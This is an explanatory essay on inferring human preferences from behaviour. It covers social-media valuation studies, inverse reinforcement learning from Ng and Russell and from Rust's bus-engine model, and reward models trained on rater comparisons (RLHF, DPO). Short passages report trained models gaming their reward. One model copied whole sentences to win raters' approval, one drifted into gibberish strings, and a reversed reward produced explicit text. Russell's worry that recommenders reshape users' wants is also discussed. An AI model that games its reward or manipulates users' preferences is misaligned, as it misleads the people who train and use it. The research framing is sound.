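Someone with perfect self-control can also spend hours on a platform that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can't* (2023), Bursztyn described the common assumption they were questioning, that if someone has to be paid to stop using a product, the product must be giving them value.

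According to Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026), who worked with Bursztyn on the experiment, it involved more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers asked students to value four weeks of access in several situations. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the averages for TikTok:

| Situation | Average value of four weeks of TikTok |
|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | $55 |
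| The student leaves when fewer others are using it | $39 |
| The whole campus leaves, valued by users | −$24 |
| The whole campus leaves, valued by users and non-users | −$43 |

A negative value means that students would pay for TikTok to disappear from campus. The two figures for users are consistent because they compare TikTok with different things. The $55 is the difference between being on TikTok with everyone else and being the only one off it. The −$24 is the difference between everyone being on it and nobody being on it. Together they imply that users value having nobody on TikTok $79 (55 + 24) more than being the only one off it. The threat of being left out is therefore large enough to explain the whole $55. When asked why they used something they wished would vanish, students most often cited fear of missing out.

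The choice assumption holds here, since students' choices show that they prefer using TikTok to being the only one without it. But no individual can choose a campus without TikTok, so records of individual use can't reveal that many students would prefer one. A company that saw only those records, or only the $55, would conclude that TikTok makes students better off.

College students live close together and may fear missing out more than most people do. They may also have taken the question about deactivating TikTok for a whole campus less seriously, because researchers would find that far harder to do than deactivating it for one person. The experiments used financial incentives, but the registration, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, 2025), describes one of the three studies as a survey about hypothetical TikTok deactivations. The students were also predicting what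 life without TikTok would be like. Facebook users changed their valuations after a month away, and students might raise or lower theirs after a month on a campus without TikTok.

The studies by Brynjolfsson, Allcott and Bursztyn and their colleagues all used choices with money at stake, so economists were using the revealed preference method to test its own inference from choice to welfare. Their results differed mainly because they offered people different alternatives. People want money to leave a platform on their own, will pay to limit their future use, and may pay more for everyone to leave together.

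### The case for engagement and the trouble with surveys

People keep coming back to feeds ranked by engagement, which gives platforms a serious argument for ranking that way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a 2023 meeting where 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms, compared what they knew. Several platforms had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In experiments in 2020, a similar feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

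But retention, meaning whether people keep using a platform, is still behaviour, and the students who used TikTok while wishing it did not exist would count as retained.

Engagement can also rise at first and fall later, much as the two-selves model predicts. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from removing the filters against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active by most measures. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group by three months. In both cases, a two-week test would have favored the version that led to lower engagement in the long run.

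The main alternative is to ask people about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. Because few people answer, the companies predict everyone else's answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform said the correlation between predicted and actual answers is typically about 0.2, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

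Answers also depend on the question. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and they rarely give less than a 4 on a five-point scale. Companies can choose a question for the answers it gets, and stated preferences collected this way partly reflect what the company hoped to hear. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can search for an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation.

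Defenders of engagement metrics can also argue that people's answers describe who they would like to be, as Netflix in effect assumed about members who praised documentaries but watched comedies. The addiction experiment partly answers this argument, because people who keep a restrictive time limit for weeks are doing more than describing an ideal. But its evidence covers only how much people use their phones, not how they choose between content such as documentaries and comedies.

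Surveys can still improve a feed in limited ways. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, and scores on the same survey rose by 3.3%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

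Companies have had much less success in raising well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% and had no effect on well-being.

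These results do not show that ranking is harmless. Quitting Facebook or Instagram changed people's mood by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so reordering the posts could hardly have a larger effect. A test of two versions needs about 25,600 survey answers to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, according to the sample-size formula in Kohavi and colleagues' guide. Such tests also miss any effect that ranking has on what people post, because they change the feed for some users while the people who write the posts carry on as before.

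Platforms could let people adjust their own feeds instead of guessing what they want, but most of the platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users touch such controls. This may reflect the default settings, though defenders of engagement can read it as satisfaction with the feed. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hides like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default.

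## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

A feed can predict a user's next click without modelling the user's goals. In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that machines should try to infer people's goals from what they do, a problem he called inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* describes the task as observing an agent's behaviour over time, with a model of its environment if one is available, and determining the reward function the agent is optimising.

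In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine learns by trial and error to maximise it. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Driving is harder, because someone would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. With inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer instead records a good driver, and a program looks for a reward that would explain the driving. Another machine can then train on that reward.

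### Two states and many rewards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, presents three methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It describes behaviour using states, actions and a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state.

Suppose a person is always in one of two states, the house or the garden, and chooses each hour where to spend the next one. Their policy is always to choose the garden. Each hour of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes in an hour and 0.81 if it comes in two.

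Let G be the reward for an hour in the garden and H the reward for an hour in the house. Someone who stays in the garden collects G + 0.9G + 0.81G and so on, which adds up to 10G. Someone who starts in the house and then goes out for good collects H + 9G. The policy is optimal if being in the garden is worth at least as much as being in the house:

10G ≥ H + 9G, or simply G ≥ H.

Rewards of 1 for the garden and 0 for the house meet this condition. So do 100 and 0, and so do −1 and −5, which would mean that the person dislikes both places. Zero for both also meets it, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good.

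For larger problems, Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward in each state, γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), and I is the identity matrix. P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative. The last two terms give the long-run value of each state, and the first bracket compares where the two actions lead.

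Ng and Russell called the surplus of solutions "degeneracy" and added rules for choosing among them. One rule picks the reward that makes the observed action look as much better than the next best as possible, within a limit on the size of rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the garden gets 1 and the house gets −1. Nothing the person did suggests that they dislike the house, so the −1 comes entirely from the rule. Another rule penalises large rewards to keep the answer simple. In this example, a heavy enough penalty brings back the solution in which every reward is zero.

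The third method needs only a sample of the expert's behaviour. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed. A program picks weights that make the expert's behaviour score higher than some rival policies, trains a new policy to maximise the resulting reward, adds that policy to the rivals and repeats.

All three methods start with a record that somebody has already divided into states and actions. *IRL in General Environments* notes that researchers often don't specify how to turn raw observations into such a record, or how to determine what else the person could have done. In Samuelson's theory, prices and a budget determined the alternatives.

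### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s. Robert Miller (1984) inferred what workers gained from different occupations from when they changed jobs. Ariel Pakes (1986) estimated what patents were worth from whether their holders paid the renewal fees. John Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintaining the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin.

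Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Keeping an engine saved money immediately, but an engine with more miles on it cost more to run and was more likely to break down. The state was the engine's mileage, the actions were "keep" and "replace", and the unknown reward was the cost of each action as Zurcher saw it. An economist who estimated those costs could predict how many engines he would buy if their price rose.

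*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) describes Rust's method as one loop inside another. The inner loop computes the best policy for someone who faces a guessed set of costs. The outer loop calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be under that policy, and adjusts the guess to make those decisions more probable.

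Zurcher might replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage, which no fixed rule based on mileage can explain. Rust therefore extended McFadden's approach and added a random term to the value of each action. Zurcher could see this term but the economist could not. It might stand for a mechanic's report of a strange noise. If the random terms follow the Gumbel distribution, the probability of action a in state s is

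exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum covers every available action b. Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of everything that follows, and σ is the size of the random terms. This is the logit model with long-run value in place of immediate utility.

### Better actions are exponentially more likely

Computer scientists now usually make the same assumption about the people they observe, and call the formula "softmax". Each extra point of an action's long-run value multiplies the odds that a person chooses it by the same factor. People are therefore assumed to make small mistakes often and large ones rarely.

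According to Rawat and Rust, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir were the first to use this kind of formula in inverse reinforcement learning, in 2007, and treated departures from the best action as errors. Brian Ziebart and colleagues then derived it from the principle of maximum entropy. They chose the most random policy among those that match certain averages in the record, such as miles driven on motorways. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a later version of this method the most popular formulation in the field.

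Rust's model, like McFadden's, does not need the noise assumption, because Zurcher never makes a mistake in it.

The formula works well for choosing routes. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a test sample of Pittsburgh taxi journeys. Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, hills and scenery. This improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

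A driver who misses an exit has probably made a random slip, but the formula misreads errors that always go in the same direction. If someone plans every Monday to start a report early but always leaves it until Thursday night, a program using this formula will infer that they like working on Thursday nights.

The random term helps with degeneracy because a reward of zero everywhere now predicts that the person will choose the house and the garden equally often, which doesn't fit someone who nearly always chooses the garden. O'Briant's simulations in *Essays in Econometrics and Machine Learning* show that the economists' random terms can resolve basic identification problems in the computer scientists' early methods.

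### Borrowing or parallel invention

Rawat and Rust concluded in August 2026 that the two fields had independent origins. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017), Sharma, Kitani and Groeger also wrote that the fields "developed in parallel", and showed that Ziebart's equations are identical to the economists'.

But Russell's 1998 paper cites economics, including a 1978 study by Thomas Sargent that inferred firms' aims from how many workers they employed over time, and a 1994 paper by Rust on whether people plan as optimally as such models assume. It also cites Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives. Most of its other references are to computer science and to studies of animals, including foraging bees and the gaits of horses. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, also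 mentions Sargent, Keeney and Raiffa as forerunners, and traces the problem to a 1964 paper by the control engineer Rudolf Kalman.

So Russell knew that economists had asked a similar question. The citations do not show that he took a method from them, and the methods differ. Ng and Russell's conditions have no random term and do not use the probability of the data, which is central to Rust's approach. The softmax formula came later, and Ziebart derived it from a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. It is fair to say that the methods had independent origins, but too strong to say the same of the question.

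The two fields had early contact but exchanged little afterwards. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 paper that derived the softmax policy from random utility with Gumbel terms, rediscovering what Rust had done in 1987. The separation also left computer scientists using slower methods than they needed to. When Sharma and colleagues adopted a shortcut that the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had published in 1993, inference ran up to five times faster than with a standard method. By 2025 some researchers treated the two fields as one. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, write that the economists' models are "also known as" a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

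Economists and AI researchers, working separately, both recognised the main weakness of inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that choices over time do not determine rewards without further assumptions. Economists showed this in the 1990s, and Ng and Russell made it central to their paper.

### Rewards that fit until something changes

The random term rules out zero everywhere, but many other rewards survive, especially if a reward can depend on the action as well as the place. Here are two for the person with the garden:

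| Situation and action | Enjoys being in the garden | Enjoys pushing the door open |
|---|---|---|
| In the house, pushes the door to go out | 0 | 9 |
| In the house, stays in | 0 | 0 |
| In the garden, stays out | 1 | 0 |
| In the garden, goes back in | 1 | −9 |

The second person gets nothing from the garden, but likes opening the door to go out and hates going back in. For both people, from either place, choosing the garden is worth exactly 0.9 more in the long run than choosing the house. If σ is 1, both choose the garden 71% of the time, so we can't tell them apart by watching their choices, however long we watch.

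If the door jams, the first person has no reason to push it, since pushing no longer leads to the garden, but the second pushes it almost every hour. A robot that had learned the second reward from watching the first person would also push it almost every hour.

Cao and colleagues calculated how much of the reward function remains undetermined. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the choice probabilities provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. The example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are undetermined. Cao and colleagues also proved that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. In the example, seeing the person with both a working door and a jammed one would be enough.

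Economists more often solve the problem by assuming the reward for one action in every state. For example, they might assume that a reader who abandons a serialised novel gets a reward of zero from then on. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions about a new policy.

Machines can fail in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" by imitation, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely, but it learned a new way to crawl when the researchers used a method designed to separate the goal from the surroundings.

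### Preferences and mistakes

These remedies all assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 theorem does not make that assumption. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The person who always chooses the garden may love it and plan well, hate it and reliably pick the worst option, or want nothing and go outside by reflex. Watching what they do when the door is jammed would not help, because each explanation can predict the same behaviour in every situation.

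Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour, as a scientist normally would, isn't enough to infer what a person wants either. An explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum. One is that the person plans perfectly and wants only to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to describe both what people want and how they go wrong.

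The theorem shows that an observer needs an assumption from outside the data, but good assumptions may be easy to find. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win. Given that goal, the researchers could infer from the players' serves what the players believed about their chances, and they attributed poor choices to mistaken beliefs.

Few activities have a goal as clear as winning at tennis. When the goal is unclear, an observer can ask people what they want, or let them limit their own future choices, as in the experiments on phone use. But answers and limits are also behaviour, so the observer still has to assume which of them to trust. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and these often work well enough. The assumptions are least reliable in disputed cases, such as whether a viewer is enjoying a programme or failing to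 stop watching.

### Teaching a robot through choices

Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats people as if they were acting alone. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot what the reward is, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

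Russell gives an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie, a robot, watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip and a staple are together worth 1, but Robbie does not know how much each is worth.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to Harriet and a staple 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if she did, Robbie would make 90 more paperclips, worth 46.80. If she made one of each, Robbie would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.04 now to gain 3.20 later. The same reasoning applies whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.446 and 0.554.

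An observer relying on the choice assumption would wrongly conclude that Harriet prefers one of each to two paperclips. Like the office worker who skips enjoyable songs to steer a music service, she chooses for the effect on what comes next. Robbie infers her preference correctly only because it assumes she is teaching. The cooperative version replaces the choice assumption with an assumption about how people communicate, and it fails if they don't communicate that way.

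In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats human behaviour as the main source of evidence about preferences but warns that actions don't always reflect preferences. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, some of his moves guaranteed defeat, but it would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. A machine would need to understand how people think to infer what they want despite their mistakes. Russell also worries that a machine could satisfy people by changing what they want. His example is social media algorithms, which can get more clicks by making users more predictable.

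Russell also discusses people who enjoy others' suffering or envy their success, and draws on Harsanyi's exclusion of such preferences. This is a documented case of borrowing both an idea and some of the objections to it from welfare economics.

### Gabriel's case against revealed preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asks whether an AI system should try to follow a person's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. Gabriel treats Hadfield-Menell's approach as a version of following revealed preferences.

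Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have advantages. Machines can observe behaviour, and once they have learned from it, they can react immediately when nobody has time to give instructions. But degeneracy, where many reward functions fit the same behaviour, makes the inference unreliable. On this point he cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and Sen's 1973 paper on choice and preference. Behaviour also provides little evidence about rare events. A household robot might watch a family for years without learning what they would want it to save first in a fire.

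Gabriel's main objection is that even correctly inferring people's preferences would not show why a machine ought to act on them. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or neglect of the future. They also have preferences about how others live, including others' sexuality, and some of these preferences are malicious. Gabriel also takes up Sen's point that deprived people may learn to want little. An AI system that served their preferences would help keep them deprived.

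Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning would prevent some self-harm, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt a neighbour. Gabriel concludes that no amount of data about what people do can settle what an AI system should do. He proposes choosing principles through a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

The part of this argument about addiction and ignorance applies only to machines that treat every choice as a command. A machine that is uncertain about what people want, as Russell proposes, can treat such choices as poor evidence and give them less weight. Malice and deprivation are harder to answer because they remain problems even if the machine knows exactly what everyone wants. Russell can follow Harsanyi and exclude malicious preferences, but Gabriel's point still holds, because that exclusion comes from ethics and not from anyone's behaviour.

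The best argument for revealed preferences is that every alternative gives somebody else more say over a person's life. An AI system that pursued people's objective interests might refuse to book a mountaineer's next climb. Gabriel acknowledges that someone has to select the principles, and that it is hard to say who has the right to do so. His objections are strongest when a system's actions affect third parties or are hard to reverse. They are much weaker when a robot orders a household's bread, because last month's purchases are probably a better guide than the robot developer's views on nutrition.

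## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning normally needs someone to demonstrate the task, which nobody can do for a one-legged simulated robot learning to backflip. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues used 900 such comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach the robot to flip over and land upright repeatedly. Within five years, OpenAI and Anthropic were training language models in much the same way.

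### How a choice becomes a score

A rater picks the better of two answers that a language model has written to the same request. After collecting thousands of these picks, the developer trains a reward model to score the picked answers higher than the others, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, they took the score of the summary that the rater picked, subtracted the score of the other to get d, and applied the same Bradley–Terry penalty as RankNet,

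log(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Since such scores have no natural zero, the researchers set the average score of the summaries written by Reddit users to zero.

In the last step, the language model's reward for an answer was

R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training would write this answer, and ρ is the probability that it would have done so before this step. The number β controls how strongly the second term holds the model back. Suppose an answer scores 3, training has made it 20 times as likely as before, and β is 0.1. The deduction is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, so the reward is 2.7.

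The deduction keeps the language model close to the kind of text that raters compared. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a language model for story continuations that scored highly on a program for recognising positive reviews. Without the deduction, the model stopped writing sentences and produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

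Ziegler and colleagues extended the method from robots and video games to large language models. Their raters picked the best of four texts, and about 5,000 picks were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-2 write noticeably happier stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost any written request. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to some requests and rank the language model's answers to others. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant, updating its models weekly with new comparisons.

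Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach to reward modelling came from learning to rank, which they note has been applied to search results using click data. This documents a path from web search to reward models. The reference lists of the 2017 and 2019 papers contain no work on revealed preference, so the path does not lead back to Samuelson. Christiano also co-wrote the Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang papers, so the method passed between projects at OpenAI partly through the same people.

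### Training without a separate reward model

Training a language model against a reward model is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method relies on a formula that Ziegler and colleagues also give. If training with the reward above succeeds completely, the new probability π of an answer is proportional to

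ρ × e^(r/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = β log(π/ρ) + c,

where c depends on the request but is the same for every answer to it. When one subtracts one answer's score from another's, c cancels out. If answer 1 is the one the rater picked, the developer can therefore replace d in the penalty with

d = β log(π₁/ρ₁) − β log(π₂/ρ₂)

and adjust the language model directly to reduce the penalty. The score of an answer is now a measure of how much more likely the model has become to write it.

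The method is much simpler to run, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments it matched or beat the older one at summarising and at answering single requests. But it uses the same kind of human comparisons and still uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn them into scores, so it makes all the same assumptions about the rater even without a reward model.

### What a rater's choice reveals

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF and direct preference optimisation as based on the economic theory of revealed preference. This description fits in some ways. The rater chooses between two options, and the developer infers a preference without asking for reasons. The developer then uses a formula that economists also use to fit a score that works like a utility function.

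Other researchers call the same data stated preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classifies direct comparisons this way, and Ouyang and colleagues use the term for their own contractors' rankings. On this reading, a rater is like someone answering a survey, with nothing at stake in either answer.

Both readings assume that the pick expresses the rater's own preference. But in all five projects, the researchers told raters what to prefer:

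| Project | What raters compared | What guided their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two video clips of 1 to 2 seconds | A short description of good and bad play |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Four story continuations or summaries | Written rules and examples labelled by the researchers |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries of a Reddit post | Detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback |
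| Ouyang and colleagues | Several answers to a request | A screening test, training and written instructions |
| Bai and colleagues | Two replies in a conversation | A request to judge helpfulness or, separately, harmlessness |

Different instructions could reverse a person's choice without any change in taste. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the racing game Enduro, the rules favoured clips in which the car overtook others. In another, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, and the goal was to stay level with the other cars. Someone following the instructions in both experiments would prefer an overtaking car in the first and reject it in the second.

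An accident in Ziegler's project showed how strongly the instructions shaped the scores. Raters had to pick the happiest continuation of a story, but never one with sexually explicit content. While the researchers slept, a programming error reversed the reward. Because it also reversed the deduction for straying from the original model, the text stayed fluent. By the end of training, the model was turning every story, however innocent the opening, into the explicit text that raters had been told not to pick.

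Stiennon and colleagues said openly that they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, and they hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. The raters agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This is good evidence that the raters had learned the job, but it also means that the raters' choices mostly show what the researchers preferred. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) remarks that OpenAI's account of how it trained the InstructGPT contractors could have been describing the language model.

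Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers confuse judgments by a particular standard with overall preferences. A rater who has to pick the less harmful of two replies may choose one that they would find useless. Hausman defines a preference as an overall comparison of the options, so this pick is not a preference. Much of the data that trains chatbots seems most accurately described as judgments by the developer's standard. If so, the assumption that choices reveal preferences can fail even when raters are careful and honest.

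Raters also have preferences about their own work. On Reddit posts, Ziegler's raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers found that the model was mostly copying whole sentences. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that some raters were only checking for copying, a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, those raters' choices partly revealed a preference for finishing sooner.

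### Raters who disagree

When two raters in Ziegler and colleagues' study each picked one of the same four texts, their picks matched only 38% of the time for happy stories and 46% for Reddit summaries. Random picks would have matched 25% of the time. The researchers themselves agreed on about 60% of picks. The usual training method treats such disagreement as noise. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that collecting more picks would solve the problem. If one summary contains a mistake and another leaves out the main point, raters have to decide which fault is worse, and they can disagree without anyone making an error.

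Most requests went to a single rater, so no one could tell from the data whether an unusual choice was a mistake or a difference of opinion. An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which could have recorded how much better one text was than another. But good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. Comparisons avoid these problems by discarding information about how strongly a rater preferred one text.

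Developers also remove raters who seem unreliable. Scale AI, which supplied Ziegler's raters, mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This catches people who click at random, but it can also remove people who sincerely disagree with the trusted group.

Removing inconsistent raters can change a result even when the test of consistency is fair. Suppose that six of ten raters call an answer harmless and four call it harmful. If three of the six contradict themselves when they see the answer again, and the developer removes them, the majority label changes from harmless to harmful. Whether the new label is better depends on whether those three raters were careless or the case was close.

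### From many raters to one score

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher than B by log(60/40), or about 0.41. This difference is the same whether the other 40 raters barely care or find A humiliating, so Robbins's problem of comparing different people's utilities remains.

Training can then make a language model almost always write the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. If training succeeds completely, it multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by (60/40)^(1/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that previously wrote the two answers equally often would now write A rather than B 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred B. Direct preference optimisation has the same effect because it is designed to produce the same result.

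With more than two answers, the majority's favourite may not get the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that pooling comparisons from raters who differ in ways the developer cannot see amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. The reward model's scores follow the same order when raters compare every pair equally often, because the fit then depends only on how many comparisons each answer wins.

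| Ranking | Raters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| B, then C, then A | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons gives B the highest score, about 0.3 points above A. That gap predicts that 58% of raters would pick B over A, but 60% picked A. Without C, A would score 0.41 points above B, so a developer can change which answer wins by adding a third one that nobody ranks first.

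B is arguably the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. But the developer didn't choose this voting rule, and raters can exploit it. A rater who wants A to win could falsely rank B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so developers can at least see where raters may disagree.

Micha checks the standard method against two requirements from voting theory. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the final ranking should place that answer higher. And if some possible reward function gives a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, the method should produce that ranking. When the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard method can fail both requirements. The first failure is more surprising, because Arrow treated respect for unanimity as a basic condition and every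 standard voting method meets it. Micha describes a different rule that meets both. The proofs cover weighted sums, but the neural networks that score chatbot answers are more flexible, so the results do not show how often these failures occur in practice.

Adding a second standard creates another trade-off. *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, explains that Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained one version of their assistant on both. Combining the two into a final score requires weighting one against the other, much as Facebook weighted comments against likes, but no rater had to say how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness.

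### Testing what people compare

Raters might follow their instructions perfectly and still compare options in a way that the formula gets wrong. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on this with an example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no damage, but Knox and colleagues expect people to prefer the second.

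They proposed that people look at regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

V is the highest total reward available from a given point onwards. Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the destination give a total reward of −2 and leave three to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. Two steps in the wrong direction also give −2 but leave seven to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The sum of rewards is −2 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the good route from the bad one.

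To test the two theories, the researchers recruited people online, taught them a delivery game in which the rewards were amounts of money, and asked them which of two short routes was better. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret theory gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing (average penalties for wrong predictions of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Regret did better, but neither theory predicted individual choices well. When there were few comparisons, reward functions learned using regret also led to good driving more often than those learned using summed reward, while both did well with many.

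When reward is summed over each clip, comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot show whether the van should arrive or keep going. If each step earned 1 instead of losing 1, the difference between the two sums would be the same, but the best plan would be to drive around forever. This is another form of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning.

Knox and colleagues' test does not apply directly to chatbots, because developers usually treat a whole answer as one step, which leaves no series of rewards to sum. But raters may still judge an answer by what it is likely to lead to. For example, a clarifying question gives no help by itself, but it makes a useful second answer more likely.

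### Whose preferences the method serves

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general way to make AI systems do what people want. They claimed that, with enough feedback, the approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", to the user's preferences, and to the legal or social framework (quoted in Lambert et al.). In the paper on InstructGPT, a project Leike later co-led, Ouyang and colleagues make the narrower claim that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

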